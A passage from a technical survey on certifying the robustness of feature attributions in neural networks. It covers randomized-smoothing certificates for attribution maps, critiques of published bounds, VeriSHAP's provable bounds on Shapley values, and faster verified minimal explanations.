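
The first step turns the map into a two-class segmentation of the image. Anani and colleagues can therefore use the procedure that *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) developed for networks that label every pixel.

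Nobody can compute the true vote share of a large network, so the procedure estimates it and certifies a pixel only when the evidence is strong enough. Anani and colleagues use $n = 100$ copies, a threshold of $\tau = 0.75$ and an error probability of $\alpha = 0.001$. With these settings, at least 89 of the 100 copies must agree to certify a single pixel. If the true share were exactly 75%, that would happen about four times in 10,000. The first feature in the example above has a true share of 80%, so 100 copies would rarely be enough to certify it.

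A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so testing each one separately with an error probability of 0.001 could wrongly certify about 50 of them. Fischer and colleagues identify this multiple-testing problem as one of the main obstacles to certifying segmentations. The simplest correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of pixels, which raises the required agreement to 96 of the 100 copies.

The number of copies also limits how high the threshold $\tau$ can be set. When Anani and colleagues raised $\tau$ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every attribution method. This would happen with any method, because 100 copies are too few for that threshold. If each copy had a 95% chance of agreeing, all 100 would agree with probability $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, which is more than $\alpha$, so even a unanimous vote could not certify a pixel. At least 135 copies would be needed.

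### How small the certified perturbations are

The radius is a Euclidean length over all input values, and a colour image of this size has 150,528 of them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.17 covers a change of 43 brightness levels out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel, or a change of one level in about 1,850 values. Spread evenly over the whole image, the change is about a tenth of a level per value, which is less than an ordinary image file can record.

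These certificates do not cover the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues, which first exposed the problem and changed pixels by up to 8 levels. Changing every pixel by 8 levels produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 12, roughly 70 times the certified radius. Even a change of 2 levels everywhere is 18 times the radius. Certifying the smaller change with $\tau = 0.75$ would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.5, several times the full brightness range, which would leave nothing of the image.

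### Which maps keep their pixels

Anani and colleagues tested twelve attribution methods:

- Five pass scores back through the network: the gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, the input multiplied by the gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
- Five weight the network's internal feature maps: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
- Two hide parts of the image: occlusion, and RISE, which uses thousands of random masks.

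The models were ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Because the tests required a lot of computation, they used only 100 ImageNet photographs, all of which ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence. LRP and CAM were not available for the transformer.

To measure localisation, Anani and colleagues arranged photographs of four different classes in a two-by-two grid and asked for the attribution of one class. Their score, Certified GridPG, is the share of the pixels certified as important that lie in the correct photograph. Random placement would give 25%. The main results for ResNet-18, with maps computed at the input layer, were:

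| Attribution method | Share of pixels certified | Certified GridPG |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | Highest of all | Near 100% for $K = 10$% |
| LRP | Second highest | Near 100% for $K = 10$% |
| Occlusion | Much lower than RISE | Near 100% for $K = 10$% |
| Other backpropagation methods | About 0% | High for the gradient, lowest for guided backpropagation |
| CAM family | Low | Worse than random |

Neither column is sufficient alone. Certified GridPG does not depend on how many pixels a method certifies, so a map with 20 certified pixels, all in the right photograph, scores 100%. The gradient can therefore localise well while abstaining almost everywhere. The share of certified pixels includes those certified as unimportant, so with $K = 10$%, a map could have most of its pixels certified but none of them certified as important.

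More pixels are certified for nearly all methods when the attributions are computed at the network's final spatial layer and the coarse map is enlarged to the size of the image. CAM and Grad-CAM, which failed at the input, then localise almost perfectly for $K = 10$%. The gradient and guided backpropagation have the highest certification rates on the convolutional networks, but their localisation is no better than chance. On ResNet-18, they produce almost the same grid pattern for every image.

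RISE does well at both layers and on all five models, including the transformer, where the CAM family does poorly. Anani and colleagues attribute RISE's performance to its random masks, whereas occlusion uses a regular grid of positions. Its coarseness probably helps too, because RISE draws its masks on a 6-by-6 grid and averages over 6,000 of them, so its maps contain little fine detail for noise to disturb.

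To test faithfulness, Anani and colleagues deleted the pixels certified as important, starting with those certified for the smallest $K$, and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class. At the input layer of ResNet-18, confidence fell most steeply for LRP and RISE and least for Grad-CAM. The comparison favours methods that certify many pixels, because more of the image is deleted for them. At the final layer, deleting the gradient's uninformative grid patterns also caused steep drops, which Anani and colleagues attribute to artefacts of the deletion. A steep drop is therefore weak evidence that a map marks the right pixels.

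### What the smoothed map loses

All these guarantees apply to the smoothed, thresholded map, not to the one that the attribution method produces for the original image. In the example with the kink, the gradient at $(1, 0.99)$ is $(2, 0)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the first feature gets only 51% of the votes, so the method abstains. Averaging the gradients instead of voting gives $(1.51, 0.49)$. Both results reasonably describe how the function behaves near this point, but neither is the gradient at the point itself.

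More noise gives a larger radius and a less detailed map. At $(1, 0.7)$, doubling $\sigma$ to 0.5 would double the radius to 0.34, but the first feature's share of the vote would fall from 80% to 66%, so the method would abstain. When Anani and colleagues raised the radius for images from 0.10 to 0.17 and then 0.22 (noise of about 0.15, 0.25 and 0.33 at $\tau = 0.75$), most methods certified fewer pixels at each step. The noise also makes the network less accurate, and the certificate does not require the noisy copies to keep their label.

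The amount of computation depends on the attribution method. Computing 100 gradient maps takes 100 forward and backward passes, which run in seconds on a modern processor, while computing 100 RISE maps takes 600,000 forward passes for a single image.

### Earlier certificates for the top pixels

The first certificate of this kind, by Levine and colleagues, covers the map as a whole, with a lower limit on the top-$K$ overlap. Let $s_j$ be the $j$-th largest smoothed score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\rho$ the Euclidean budget. At least $i$ of the $K$ pixels remain if

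$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(s_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Bigr) \ge s_{2K-i} .$$

The factor of 2 is needed because one score can fall while another rises. For $K = 10$ and $i = 8$, the condition compares the 8th and 12th scores. An attacker who wants to remove three of the top ten pixels must push out at least one of the first eight and bring in at least one that started in 13th place or lower, which is impossible if the 8th score cannot fall below the 12th. With $\rho = 0.03$, $\sigma = 0.15$ and an 8th score of 0.80, the condition requires the 12th score to be at most 0.67.

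Sampling error makes useful bounds hard to obtain. For an ImageNet image, Levine and colleagues calculate that the 50 noisy copies usual for SmoothGrad leave an uncertainty of 0.395 in each score, so the two scores would have to differ by at least 0.79. They used 8,192 copies instead, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.031, but the bounds for averaged gradients remained vacuous. They obtained useful bounds, for $\rho = 0.03$, only when they set the highest scores in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. Anani and colleagues use the same thresholding but identify which pixels are stable, whereas an overlap of 80% does not show which fifth may change.

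Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, sought tighter limits and covered other ways of measuring the perturbation. They borrow a measure from privacy research that limits how much the distribution of a random output can change when the input changes slightly. For budgets on the largest change to any value, they report these top-$k$ overlaps for VGG-16 on photographs with labelled objects:

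| Largest change per value | Overlap measured under attack | Overlap stated as guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| 0.03 | 0.656 | 0.508 |
| 0.04 | 0.628 | 0.271 |

The guarantee in the right-hand column cannot hold for every attribution method, although the theorem behind it assumes nothing about the method. Suppose an attacker brightens all 150,528 values of an image by 0.03. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, but it averages out over the image, so the mean brightness of a noisy copy varies by only about 0.0003. An attribution method could produce one map below the brightness halfway between the two images and an unrelated map above it. Almost every noisy copy of the original would then get the first map and almost every noisy copy of the brighter image the second, so the overlap could be zero. The printed proof calculates the effect of the noise for a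 single value but does not sum the effects over all values. The standard Gaussian noise calculation for Euclidean budgets does include this sum, so the objection does not apply there.

The measured overlaps are inconclusive, because Liu and colleagues designed the attack against the ordinary gradient map and then reused the attacked images to test the smoothed one. Their practical result is more convincing. With only five noisy copies, their maps were more than twice as stable under this attack as those of Levine and colleagues.

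### Uniform smoothing and the angle between two maps

A vote discards the sizes of the scores. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, keep them and try to limit the angle between two averaged maps. They average the attribution $g$ over points drawn evenly from a ball of radius $r$ around the input:

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,[g(x + \eta)], \qquad \|\eta\|_2 \le r .$$

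When the input moves, the ball moves with it. Points that belong to both the old and the new ball contribute equally to both averages, so only the remaining points can cause a change. If no attribution vector is longer than $M$, the length of the change is at most

$$a = M\,\frac{V_U}{V_S},$$

where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ the volume that lies in exactly one of the two. With $c = \|h(x)\|_2$, Wang and Kong state that the cosine similarity of the two averaged maps is at least $c/\sqrt{c^2 + a^2}$.

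For integrated gradients and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the reported lower bounds range from 0.30 to 0.64 on handwritten digits, depending on the network and the radius, and from 0.26 to 0.30 on ImageNet. In attacks on 200,000 digit images for each setting, none fell below its bound.

The bound incorrectly assumes that the most harmful change is perpendicular to $h(x)$. A change that also points partly backwards turns the vector further, so the correct limit is $\sqrt{1 - a^2/c^2}$. For $a = 0.75c$, the stated formula gives 0.80 and the corrected one 0.66. If $a$ is larger than $c$, the change can reverse the vector completely, and there is no guarantee. The stated formula gives less than 0.71 in exactly these cases, and all the bounds just quoted are below 0.71, so none of them is guaranteed.

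Some of the reported figures are also higher than the formula allows. An average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, so $c$ is at most $M$. For digits with $r = 3.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the formula therefore gives at most 0.46, but the highest reported value is 0.64. At that radius, even in the best case, the corrected bound gives a guarantee only for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.17.

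The approach is sound in principle, and the tests are some evidence that the direction of an averaged map is hard to change by much, but they are not evidence of a certificate. Averaging also doesn't always help against an attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised the top-1,000 overlap for integrated gradients from 47% to 53% on an ordinary network, but lowered it from 71% to 67% on one trained with *Robust Attribution Regularization*.

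### What smoothing would mean for SHAP

The twelve methods that Anani and colleagues tested do not include SHAP, but their scheme would apply to it without modification because it uses only the finished attribution map. It would also tolerate noisy SHAP estimates, since the lemma holds for random functions. If every noisy copy draws its own coalitions, the sampling error becomes part of the vote. A feature whose rank depends on which coalitions are drawn gets a split vote, and the scheme abstains. The certificate would cover the smoothed estimate, not the exact SHAP values.

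The obstacle for images is the amount of computation. Lin and colleagues used 20,000 random coalitions to explain one image with ResNet-50. Doing this for 100 noisy copies would require 2 million evaluations of the network, more than three times as many as RISE. Using fewer coalitions per copy would reduce the computation but produce more abstentions. The image patches would also have to stay fixed, since Huang and colleagues showed how much a new segmentation can change the scores.

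Tree models are a more promising case, because TreeSHAP is fast and smoothing removes the trees' sudden steps. In the small decision tree with baseline $(0, 0)$, moving the input from $(1, 0.49)$ to $(1, 0.51)$ changes the SHAP values from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. When the SHAP values are averaged over Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$, the same move changes them only from $(0.74, 0.25)$ to $(0.73, 0.26)$.

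Shapley values are linear in the value function, so the averaged SHAP values are the exact Shapley values of the averaged coalition outputs. They add up to the model's average output over the noisy copies, which is 0.99 at the first point, rather than its output of 1 at the point itself.

Linearity also provides a guarantee where Lin and colleagues' theorem provides none. If a model's output lies between 0 and 1, the lemma of Levine and colleagues implies that each averaged coalition output changes by at most $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of distance. By Lin and colleagues' argument, each averaged SHAP value then changes by at most $0.8/\sigma$ per unit. For the two points above, which are 0.02 apart, the bound is 0.064 and the actual change is about 0.016.

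Gaussian noise makes sense only for continuous features. Adding 0.25 to an applicant's age in years is harmless, but adding it to a yes-or-no feature creates a value that cannot occur, which a tree may treat as either yes or no. Smoothing by masking features at random avoids this problem but gives a different kind of guarantee.

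## Verified SHAP: provable bounds on Shapley values

Randomized smoothing would certify an average of SHAP estimates, but certifying the SHAP values themselves requires their exact values or proven bounds on them. Evaluating every coalition soon becomes impractical for a neural network with more than about 20 features. VeriSHAP, the algorithm that Boetius and colleagues published in 2026, uses bound propagation to handle many coalitions at once. It computes lower and upper bounds on each SHAP value and tightens them until they meet at the exact value. These bounds hold for one fixed input, not for perturbations of it, though the method could extend to a box of inputs.

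### Why exact SHAP values are hard to compute

SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the data, so anyone who can compute all the SHAP values can also compute that average. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, conversely, a fast algorithm for the average gives a fast algorithm for the SHAP values when the features are independent.

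For many models, computing the average output amounts to counting. For example, it can reveal how many subsets of {1, 2, 3} add up to 3, half the total. A steep logistic regression with three yes-or-no inputs, weighted 1, 2 and 3, can output almost exactly 1 when the weights of the "yes" inputs add up to more than 3, and almost exactly 0 otherwise. Its average over the eight possible inputs is almost exactly 3/8, so three subsets add up to more than 3. By symmetry, three add up to less than 3, which leaves two subsets, {3} and {1, 2}, that add up to 3.

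For long lists of large numbers, this counting problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Van den Broeck and colleagues use it to prove that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for logistic regression. Logistic regression is a special case of neural networks with sigmoid activations, so the result applies to them too.

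That proof does not settle the case VeriSHAP addresses. With a single baseline or 100 background examples, the average output is easy to compute, but the SHAP values can still be hard to compute. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for baseline removal using weighted voting. Suppose three committee members have 50, 49 and 1 votes. If a motion needs 51 votes, the third member is decisive when only the first agrees. If it needs 52, the third member is never decisive. No fast algorithm can determine for every committee whether a given member is ever decisive, unless P = NP.

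Marzouk and colleagues build such votes into sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks. An ordinary ReLU network needs only two neurons. Let $n_j$ be the whole number of votes of member $j$, $q$ the number needed, and $x_j = 1$ if member $j$ agrees. Then

$$f(x) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_j n_j x_j - q + 1\Bigr) - \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_j n_j x_j - q\Bigr)$$

is 1 if the motion passes and 0 if it fails. At the input where everyone agrees, with a baseline of zeros, a member's SHAP value is positive exactly when that member can be decisive.

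These results concern the worst case. Marzouk and colleagues show that fast exact algorithms exist for linear models, decision trees and ensembles that sum their trees' outputs, under baseline and marginal removal. The problem is NP-hard for ensembles whose trees decide by majority vote. Shapley values for a particular neural network may also be much easier to compute than in the worst case, and VeriSHAP tries to exploit this.

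### Bounding many coalitions at once

VeriSHAP sorts the coalitions $S$ without feature $i$ into groups, or branches, and finds limits on the contribution $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ within each. Each branch includes certain features, excludes others and leaves the rest undecided. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start with a single branch in which every feature except $i$ is undecided.
2. Describe each coalition by a mask $m$, with $m_j = 1$ if feature $j$ is present and $m_j = 0$ if it is removed. With baseline $b$, the $j$-th input to the network is $m_j x_j + (1 - m_j) b_j$. Let each undecided $m_j$ take any value in $[0, 1]$, which turns the branch into a box, and use linear bound propagation to find limits on the contribution over that box.
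3. Multiply each branch's limits by its total Shapley weight and add up the results. This gives a lower and an upper limit on the SHAP value.
4. Take the branches with the largest weighted gaps between their limits. Split each one on an undecided feature, into the coalitions that include it and those that exclude it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new branches until the limits are close enough or meet.

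Given a background set, the algorithm computes bounds for each example in the set and averages them. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) had already used a similar scheme to bound the probabilities of a network's outputs.

Step 2 allows inputs that no coalition produces, such as one in which a feature is half removed. The extra inputs can only widen the limits, so the method stays sound. On three small datasets, Boetius and colleagues found that these inputs widened the limits very little, and that almost all the slack came from bound propagation.

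The weight in step 3 has a simple formula. If a branch includes $r$ features and excludes $s - r$, its total weight is

$$\Lambda = \frac{r!\,(s - r)!}{(s + 1)!} .$$

This is the probability that a random ordering places all the included features before $i$ and all the excluded ones after it. The undecided features do not affect this probability, so the algorithm never has to add up the weights of individual coalitions.

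A network with three features shows how a single bound can settle several coalitions. Let $f(x) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 1)$, with input $(0.9, 1.2, 0.3)$ and a baseline of zeros. The limits on the first feature's SHAP value develop as follows:

| Branches | Limits on the contribution | Weight | Limits on $\phi_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four coalitions | −0.03 to 0.93 | 1 | −0.03 to 0.93 |
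| Feature 2 included | exactly 0.9 | 1/2 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Feature 2 excluded | 0 to 0.2 | 1/2 | |
| Feature 2 included | exactly 0.9 | 1/2 | exactly 0.483 |
| Feature 2 excluded, feature 3 included | exactly 0.2 | 1/6 | |
| Both excluded | exactly 0 | 1/3 | |

When feature 2 is present, the sum inside the maximum is positive with or without feature 1. The network is linear in this branch, so feature 1 contributes 0.9 whether or not feature 3 is present. VeriSHAP can add the branch's share to the total and then discard the branch.

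The limits eventually meet because the number of coalitions is finite. Once a branch contains a single coalition, its box is a single point, where bound propagation gives the exact output. In the worst case, this takes $2^{d-1}$ branches for one feature.

For a linear model, a feature's contribution is the same for every coalition, so if the algorithm bounds the contributions of one feature at a time, the lower and upper bounds on its SHAP value are equal before any split. The version that Boetius and colleagues run loses this advantage because it bounds $v(S)$ instead, so that all features can share the same branches. For $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros, the contribution of $x_1$ is always 1. But $v(S)$ ranges from 0 to 2, so before the first split this version can only place the SHAP value of $x_1$ between −2 and 2.

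### How far the method scales

Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, an optimised program that evaluates every coalition. They used small fully connected networks on tabular data, a background set of 100 examples and a GPU with 48 GB of memory. The table gives median times in seconds over ten test inputs. A dash means the method ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit.

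| Dataset | Features | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German Credit | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
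| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

ExactSHAP is faster than VeriSHAP for up to 20 features but runs out of memory beyond that. VeriSHAP finds exact values for up to 25 features ($2^{25}$ coalitions) and reaches the 10% level on Sonar, which has $2^{60}$ coalitions.

"Within 10%" means that the midpoint of the limits is off by at most 10% of the network's output. This is a loose standard when there are many features. If 60 features shared the output equally, each would score 1.7% of it, so limits at the 10% level could not establish that the scores are positive. The Sonar limits became much tighter with more time, and for one test input they were within 1.13% after 400 seconds.

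The number of features is a poor guide to difficulty. VeriSHAP failed to find tight limits on three other datasets, all with fewer features than Sonar: Hepatitis C with 28, Lung Cancer with 56 and Online News with 58. Network size is a poor guide too. The Lung Cancer network has two hidden layers of only 4 neurons each, while the Sonar network has two of 32. On the Mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues trained networks with between 1 and 32,768 hidden neurons, and the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. They suggest that the complexity of the decision boundary matters more, since it determines how many splits the algorithm needs. The width of the first limits predicts the number of splits well, so users can recognise early when the algorithm is unlikely to find tight limits.

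Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits. They divided one image of a "2" into 64 patches and explained the network's score for "4", with an all-zero baseline. There are $2^{64}$ coalitions of these patches, more than $10^{19}$, but VeriSHAP found the exact SHAP values in 34 seconds. They say this was possible because the output was constant over many coalitions and bound propagation detected this.

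Black patches are a likely reason for the constant output. Replacing an already black patch with zeros changes nothing, so only the patches that the digit touches matter. The algorithm ran for 512 rounds with at most 4,096 splits in each, or at most $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) in total, which is roughly the number needed to separate every coalition of 21 patches. The figure of $2^{64}$ therefore probably far overstates the difficulty of this example, though one image is little evidence about others.

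The activation function also affects the running time. On the Mushroom data, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a network with 8 ReLU neurons and 670 seconds for one with 8 tanh neurons. The tanh limits were within 0.1% of the output after 61 seconds, so the last ten minutes improved them very little. A ReLU network is linear in each of its regions, so the limits can meet while a branch still contains many coalitions. Tanh is curved, so its limits tend to meet only when very few coalitions remain. However, a network with Swish, another curved activation function, took only 70 seconds, so curvature alone doesn't explain the difference.

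Bound propagation methods differ in precision and speed, and more precise methods tend to be slower. Boetius and colleagues use a hybrid that computes intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. Intervals alone reached exact values sooner on the smaller datasets, but on Sonar they were still at 29% after 400 seconds. A more precise linear method took longer per branch and ended at 1.37%, slightly worse than the hybrid.

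### Comparing two inputs without estimator noise

VeriSHAP proves bounds on the SHAP values at a given input $x$, for a given network and background set. It does not search for a perturbation, and its bounds at $x$ do not apply to any other input, however close. It can still improve the perturbation tests if it is run on both $x$ and a changed input $x'$. If it places a SHAP value in $[l, u]$ at $x$ and in $[l', u']$ at $x'$, the change must lie between $l' - u$ and $u' - l$. For example, if the SHAP value is between 0.39 and 0.41 at $x$ and between 0.45 and 0.47 at $x'$, it has risen by at least 0.04 and at most 0.08.

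When both inputs use the same background set, none of this change is sampling error. Measuring that error for a statistical estimator requires repeated runs. On Mushroom, 100 runs of Kernel SHAP at the largest sample size that fitted in memory took 346 seconds, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds. On Default, the Kernel SHAP runs took 123 seconds and the exact values took 133 seconds. The estimators did not match VeriSHAP's accuracy within the available memory in any of the three comparisons.

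Exact values also let researchers check the estimators on larger problems. Boetius and colleagues found that LeverageSHAP, a newer way of sampling coalitions, had smaller errors than Kernel SHAP. The accuracy of TreeMSR, which uses a tree model to help estimate the scores, varied widely between datasets.

For an attack on SHAP values, VeriSHAP is more useful as a final check than as part of the search. Testing 1,000 candidate inputs with it would take about 7 hours on Mushroom and almost 4 days on Auto. An attacker could search with a fast estimator, then use VeriSHAP to confirm the best candidate. If the bounds at $x$ and $x'$ do not overlap, the SHAP values at the two inputs must differ.

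### Extending the bounds to a region of inputs

The following extension is an inference from the theorem of Boetius and colleagues, which they do not state themselves. The weights $\Lambda$ do not depend on the input, so the same weighted sum works if the limits for each branch hold for all inputs in a box as well as for all coalitions in the branch. Suppose that

$$l_B \ \le\ v_{x'}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{x'}(S)\ \le\ u_B$$

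for every coalition $S$ in branch $B$ and every input $x'$ in the box. Multiplying by the Shapley weights and adding up gives

$$\sum_B \Lambda_B\, l_B\ \le\ \phi_i(x')\ \le\ \sum_B \Lambda_B\, u_B$$

for every $x'$ in the box.

With a single baseline, existing bound propagation methods could compute these limits. If each feature may change by up to $\varepsilon$, an included feature ranges over $[x_j - \varepsilon,\ x_j + \varepsilon]$ and an excluded one equals $b_j$. An undecided feature ranges over the smallest interval that contains both $[x_j - \varepsilon,\ x_j + \varepsilon]$ and $b_j$. The contribution is the difference between two network outputs, one with feature $i$ taken from $x'$ and one with feature $i$ set to $b_i$. The verifier should bound this difference as a single function, so that the other features have the same values for both outputs.

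In the two-feature network $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, take the box around $(0.9, 0.9)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a baseline of zeros. When feature 2 is absent, feature 1 contributes nothing, because $x_1$ alone never exceeds 1. When feature 2 is present, the output rises from 0 to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which lies between 0.78 and 0.82. Each case has weight one half, so

$$\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 0.78 = 0.39\ \le\ \phi_1\ \le\ 0.41 = \tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 0.82 .$$

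The same limits hold for $\phi_2$. Both scores are 0.40 at the centre of the box, so no perturbation of this size can change either by more than 0.01, whereas the Lipschitz argument allows 0.04. Around $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the gradient jumps and has no useful certificate, the same calculation bounds both SHAP values between 0 and 0.01.

Splitting coalitions would no longer be enough to make the bounds as tight as possible if the input could vary within a box. At a fixed input, a branch with one coalition is a single point, where bound propagation is exact. Over a box of inputs, the same branch contains a box, where bound propagation may be loose. The values of different coalitions may also reach their extremes at different inputs.

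The network $f(x_1, x_2) = |x_1 - x_2|$, which two ReLU neurons can compute, illustrates the second problem. With a baseline of zeros and inputs in the box within 0.01 of $(0.5, 1)$, feature 1 contributes $x_1$ when feature 2 is absent and $(x_2 - x_1) - x_2 = -x_1$ when it is present. These contributions cancel, so $\phi_1$ is exactly 0 throughout the box. But bounding them separately gives ranges of 0.49 to 0.51 and −0.51 to −0.49, whose weighted sum allows any value from −0.01 to 0.01. No coalitions remain to split, so these limits can't be tightened.

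Splitting the input box as well would solve this. Halving the range of $x_1$ narrows the limits for each half to between −0.005 and 0.005, and further cuts bring them as close to 0 as desired. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), splitting undecided neurons instead may not help unless the bound propagation takes the split into account.

In this example, keeping the limits as linear functions of the input until after the weighted sum improves them with less computation. Then $\tfrac12 x_1 - \tfrac12 x_1$ cancels, and the limits are exact without further splits. In larger networks, the linear functions would be only approximate, so splitting would still be necessary. The number of boxes would grow as quickly as it does for gradients, and each box would need its own search over coalitions.

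Searches of the preprint literature in December 2026 found no method that bounds SHAP values for every input in a box. *FocusBranch* (2026) uses a similar technique, combining a search over sets of features with bound propagation over a region of inputs, but it certifies predictions rather than SHAP values, and only against attackers who can change a few features.

Other researchers compute intervals for SHAP values but keep the input fixed. *The Distributional Uncertainty of the SHAP score in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024) varies the assumed distribution of yes-or-no features and finds the range of each SHAP value. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) varies the outputs at a tree's leaves, as if a few extra training examples with unknown labels had arrived. If 20 of the 60 examples at a leaf belong to the target class, one extra example would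 put the leaf's output between 20/61 and 21/61. With the tree's structure and the input fixed, each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs, so its bounds are easy to compute from the leaf intervals. Finding the worst way to distribute the extra examples among the leaves is the hard part.

The weights in that sum depend on which side of each split the input falls, so the intervals do not cover a perturbation that crosses a split. For trees with a fixed background set, however, the splits divide a box of inputs into cells with constant SHAP values. Running TreeSHAP once in each cell would give the exact range and so certify the box. In the small decision tree with splits at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, only the split at $x_2 = 0.5$ crosses the box within 0.02 of $(1, 0.5)$, so the only SHAP values there are $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. A box with one split for each of $k$ features has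 $2^k$ cells, so this method is practical only when few splits lie close to the input.

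## Certificates about the selected features instead of the scores

Verifiers can already check properties of a network's prediction, so it is easier to prove that a prediction stays the same than that its SHAP values do. Several groups therefore certify a set of important features instead of the scores. Their guarantees concern the prediction, or which features an explanation must include.

### Sets of features that guarantee the prediction

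A robust explanation is a set $E$ of features that guarantees the predicted class. As long as the features in $E$ keep their values, changing each of the others by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot alter the class:

$$\mathrm{class}(x') = \mathrm{class}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } x'_E = x_E \text{ and } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

In some versions, such as the one in *Slice and Explain* (2026), the other features can take any value in their range. The set of all features always provides the guarantee, so researchers look for a minimal set, from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee.

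The usual algorithm goes through the features one at a time and calls a verifier to check whether the prediction would survive if this feature could vary too. Take a classifier that accepts an applicant if $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ exceeds 3.75. The applicant $(1, 1, 1)$ scores 4, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| Feature tested | Features free to vary | Lowest possible score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 | Proved: feature 1 stays free |
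| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3.7 | Counterexample (0.9, 0.9, 1): feature 2 joins $E$ |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 3.7 | Counterexample (0.9, 1, 0.9): feature 3 joins $E$ |

The result is $E = \{2, 3\}$. One pass is enough, because a feature that breaks the guarantee when few others are free also breaks it when more are free. But the result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries the features. If it starts with features 2 and 3, it can free both (the lowest score is 3.8) and must then fix feature 1, so $E = \{1\}$. Both sets are minimal, though the second is smaller. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives another three-feature example with the same two minimal explanations.

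Finding the smallest set is much harder. For general networks, it can take exponentially many verifier calls, each an NP-hard problem, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the same is true of networks that add up separate components, even if each depends on only a few features. If each component depends on a single feature, as in the networks that *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) covers, the number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of features.

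SHAP values can change even when an explanation is robust. In the small decision tree from the SHAP tests, the set $\{1\}$ guarantees an output of 1 at both $(1, 0.49)$ and $(1, 0.51)$, yet the SHAP values change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The guarantee covers only inputs with $x_1 = 1$, but SHAP also uses the outputs at $x_1 = 0$, which differ between the two points.

If an input changes only in features outside $E$, and by at most $\varepsilon' < \varepsilon$, then $E$ is still a robust explanation at the new input for perturbations of up to $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$, though it may no longer be minimal. The certificate no longer applies if features in $E$ change.

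### Faster searches and larger networks

For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, this procedure makes 784 verifier calls. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that saves time by reusing work between consecutive calls, which differ very little. It starts each branch-and-bound search from the cases the previous call had split the problem into. To find a counterexample, it starts from the input that came closest to changing the class in the previous call and varies only the new feature. It also tests features in batches, halving any batch that fails, and stops using batches once a single feature fails. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) likewise treats the search as a series of closely related queries.

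The table gives average times in seconds per image for fully connected networks with 100 ReLU neurons. All three algorithms use the same verifier and produce explanations of the same size.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Pixels in the explanation | One feature at a time | Batches only | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.2 | 83 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.1 | 287 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
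| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 204 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

On these networks, FaVeX is 3 to 16 times as fast as the version that uses only batches, mostly because it searches for counterexamples more quickly.

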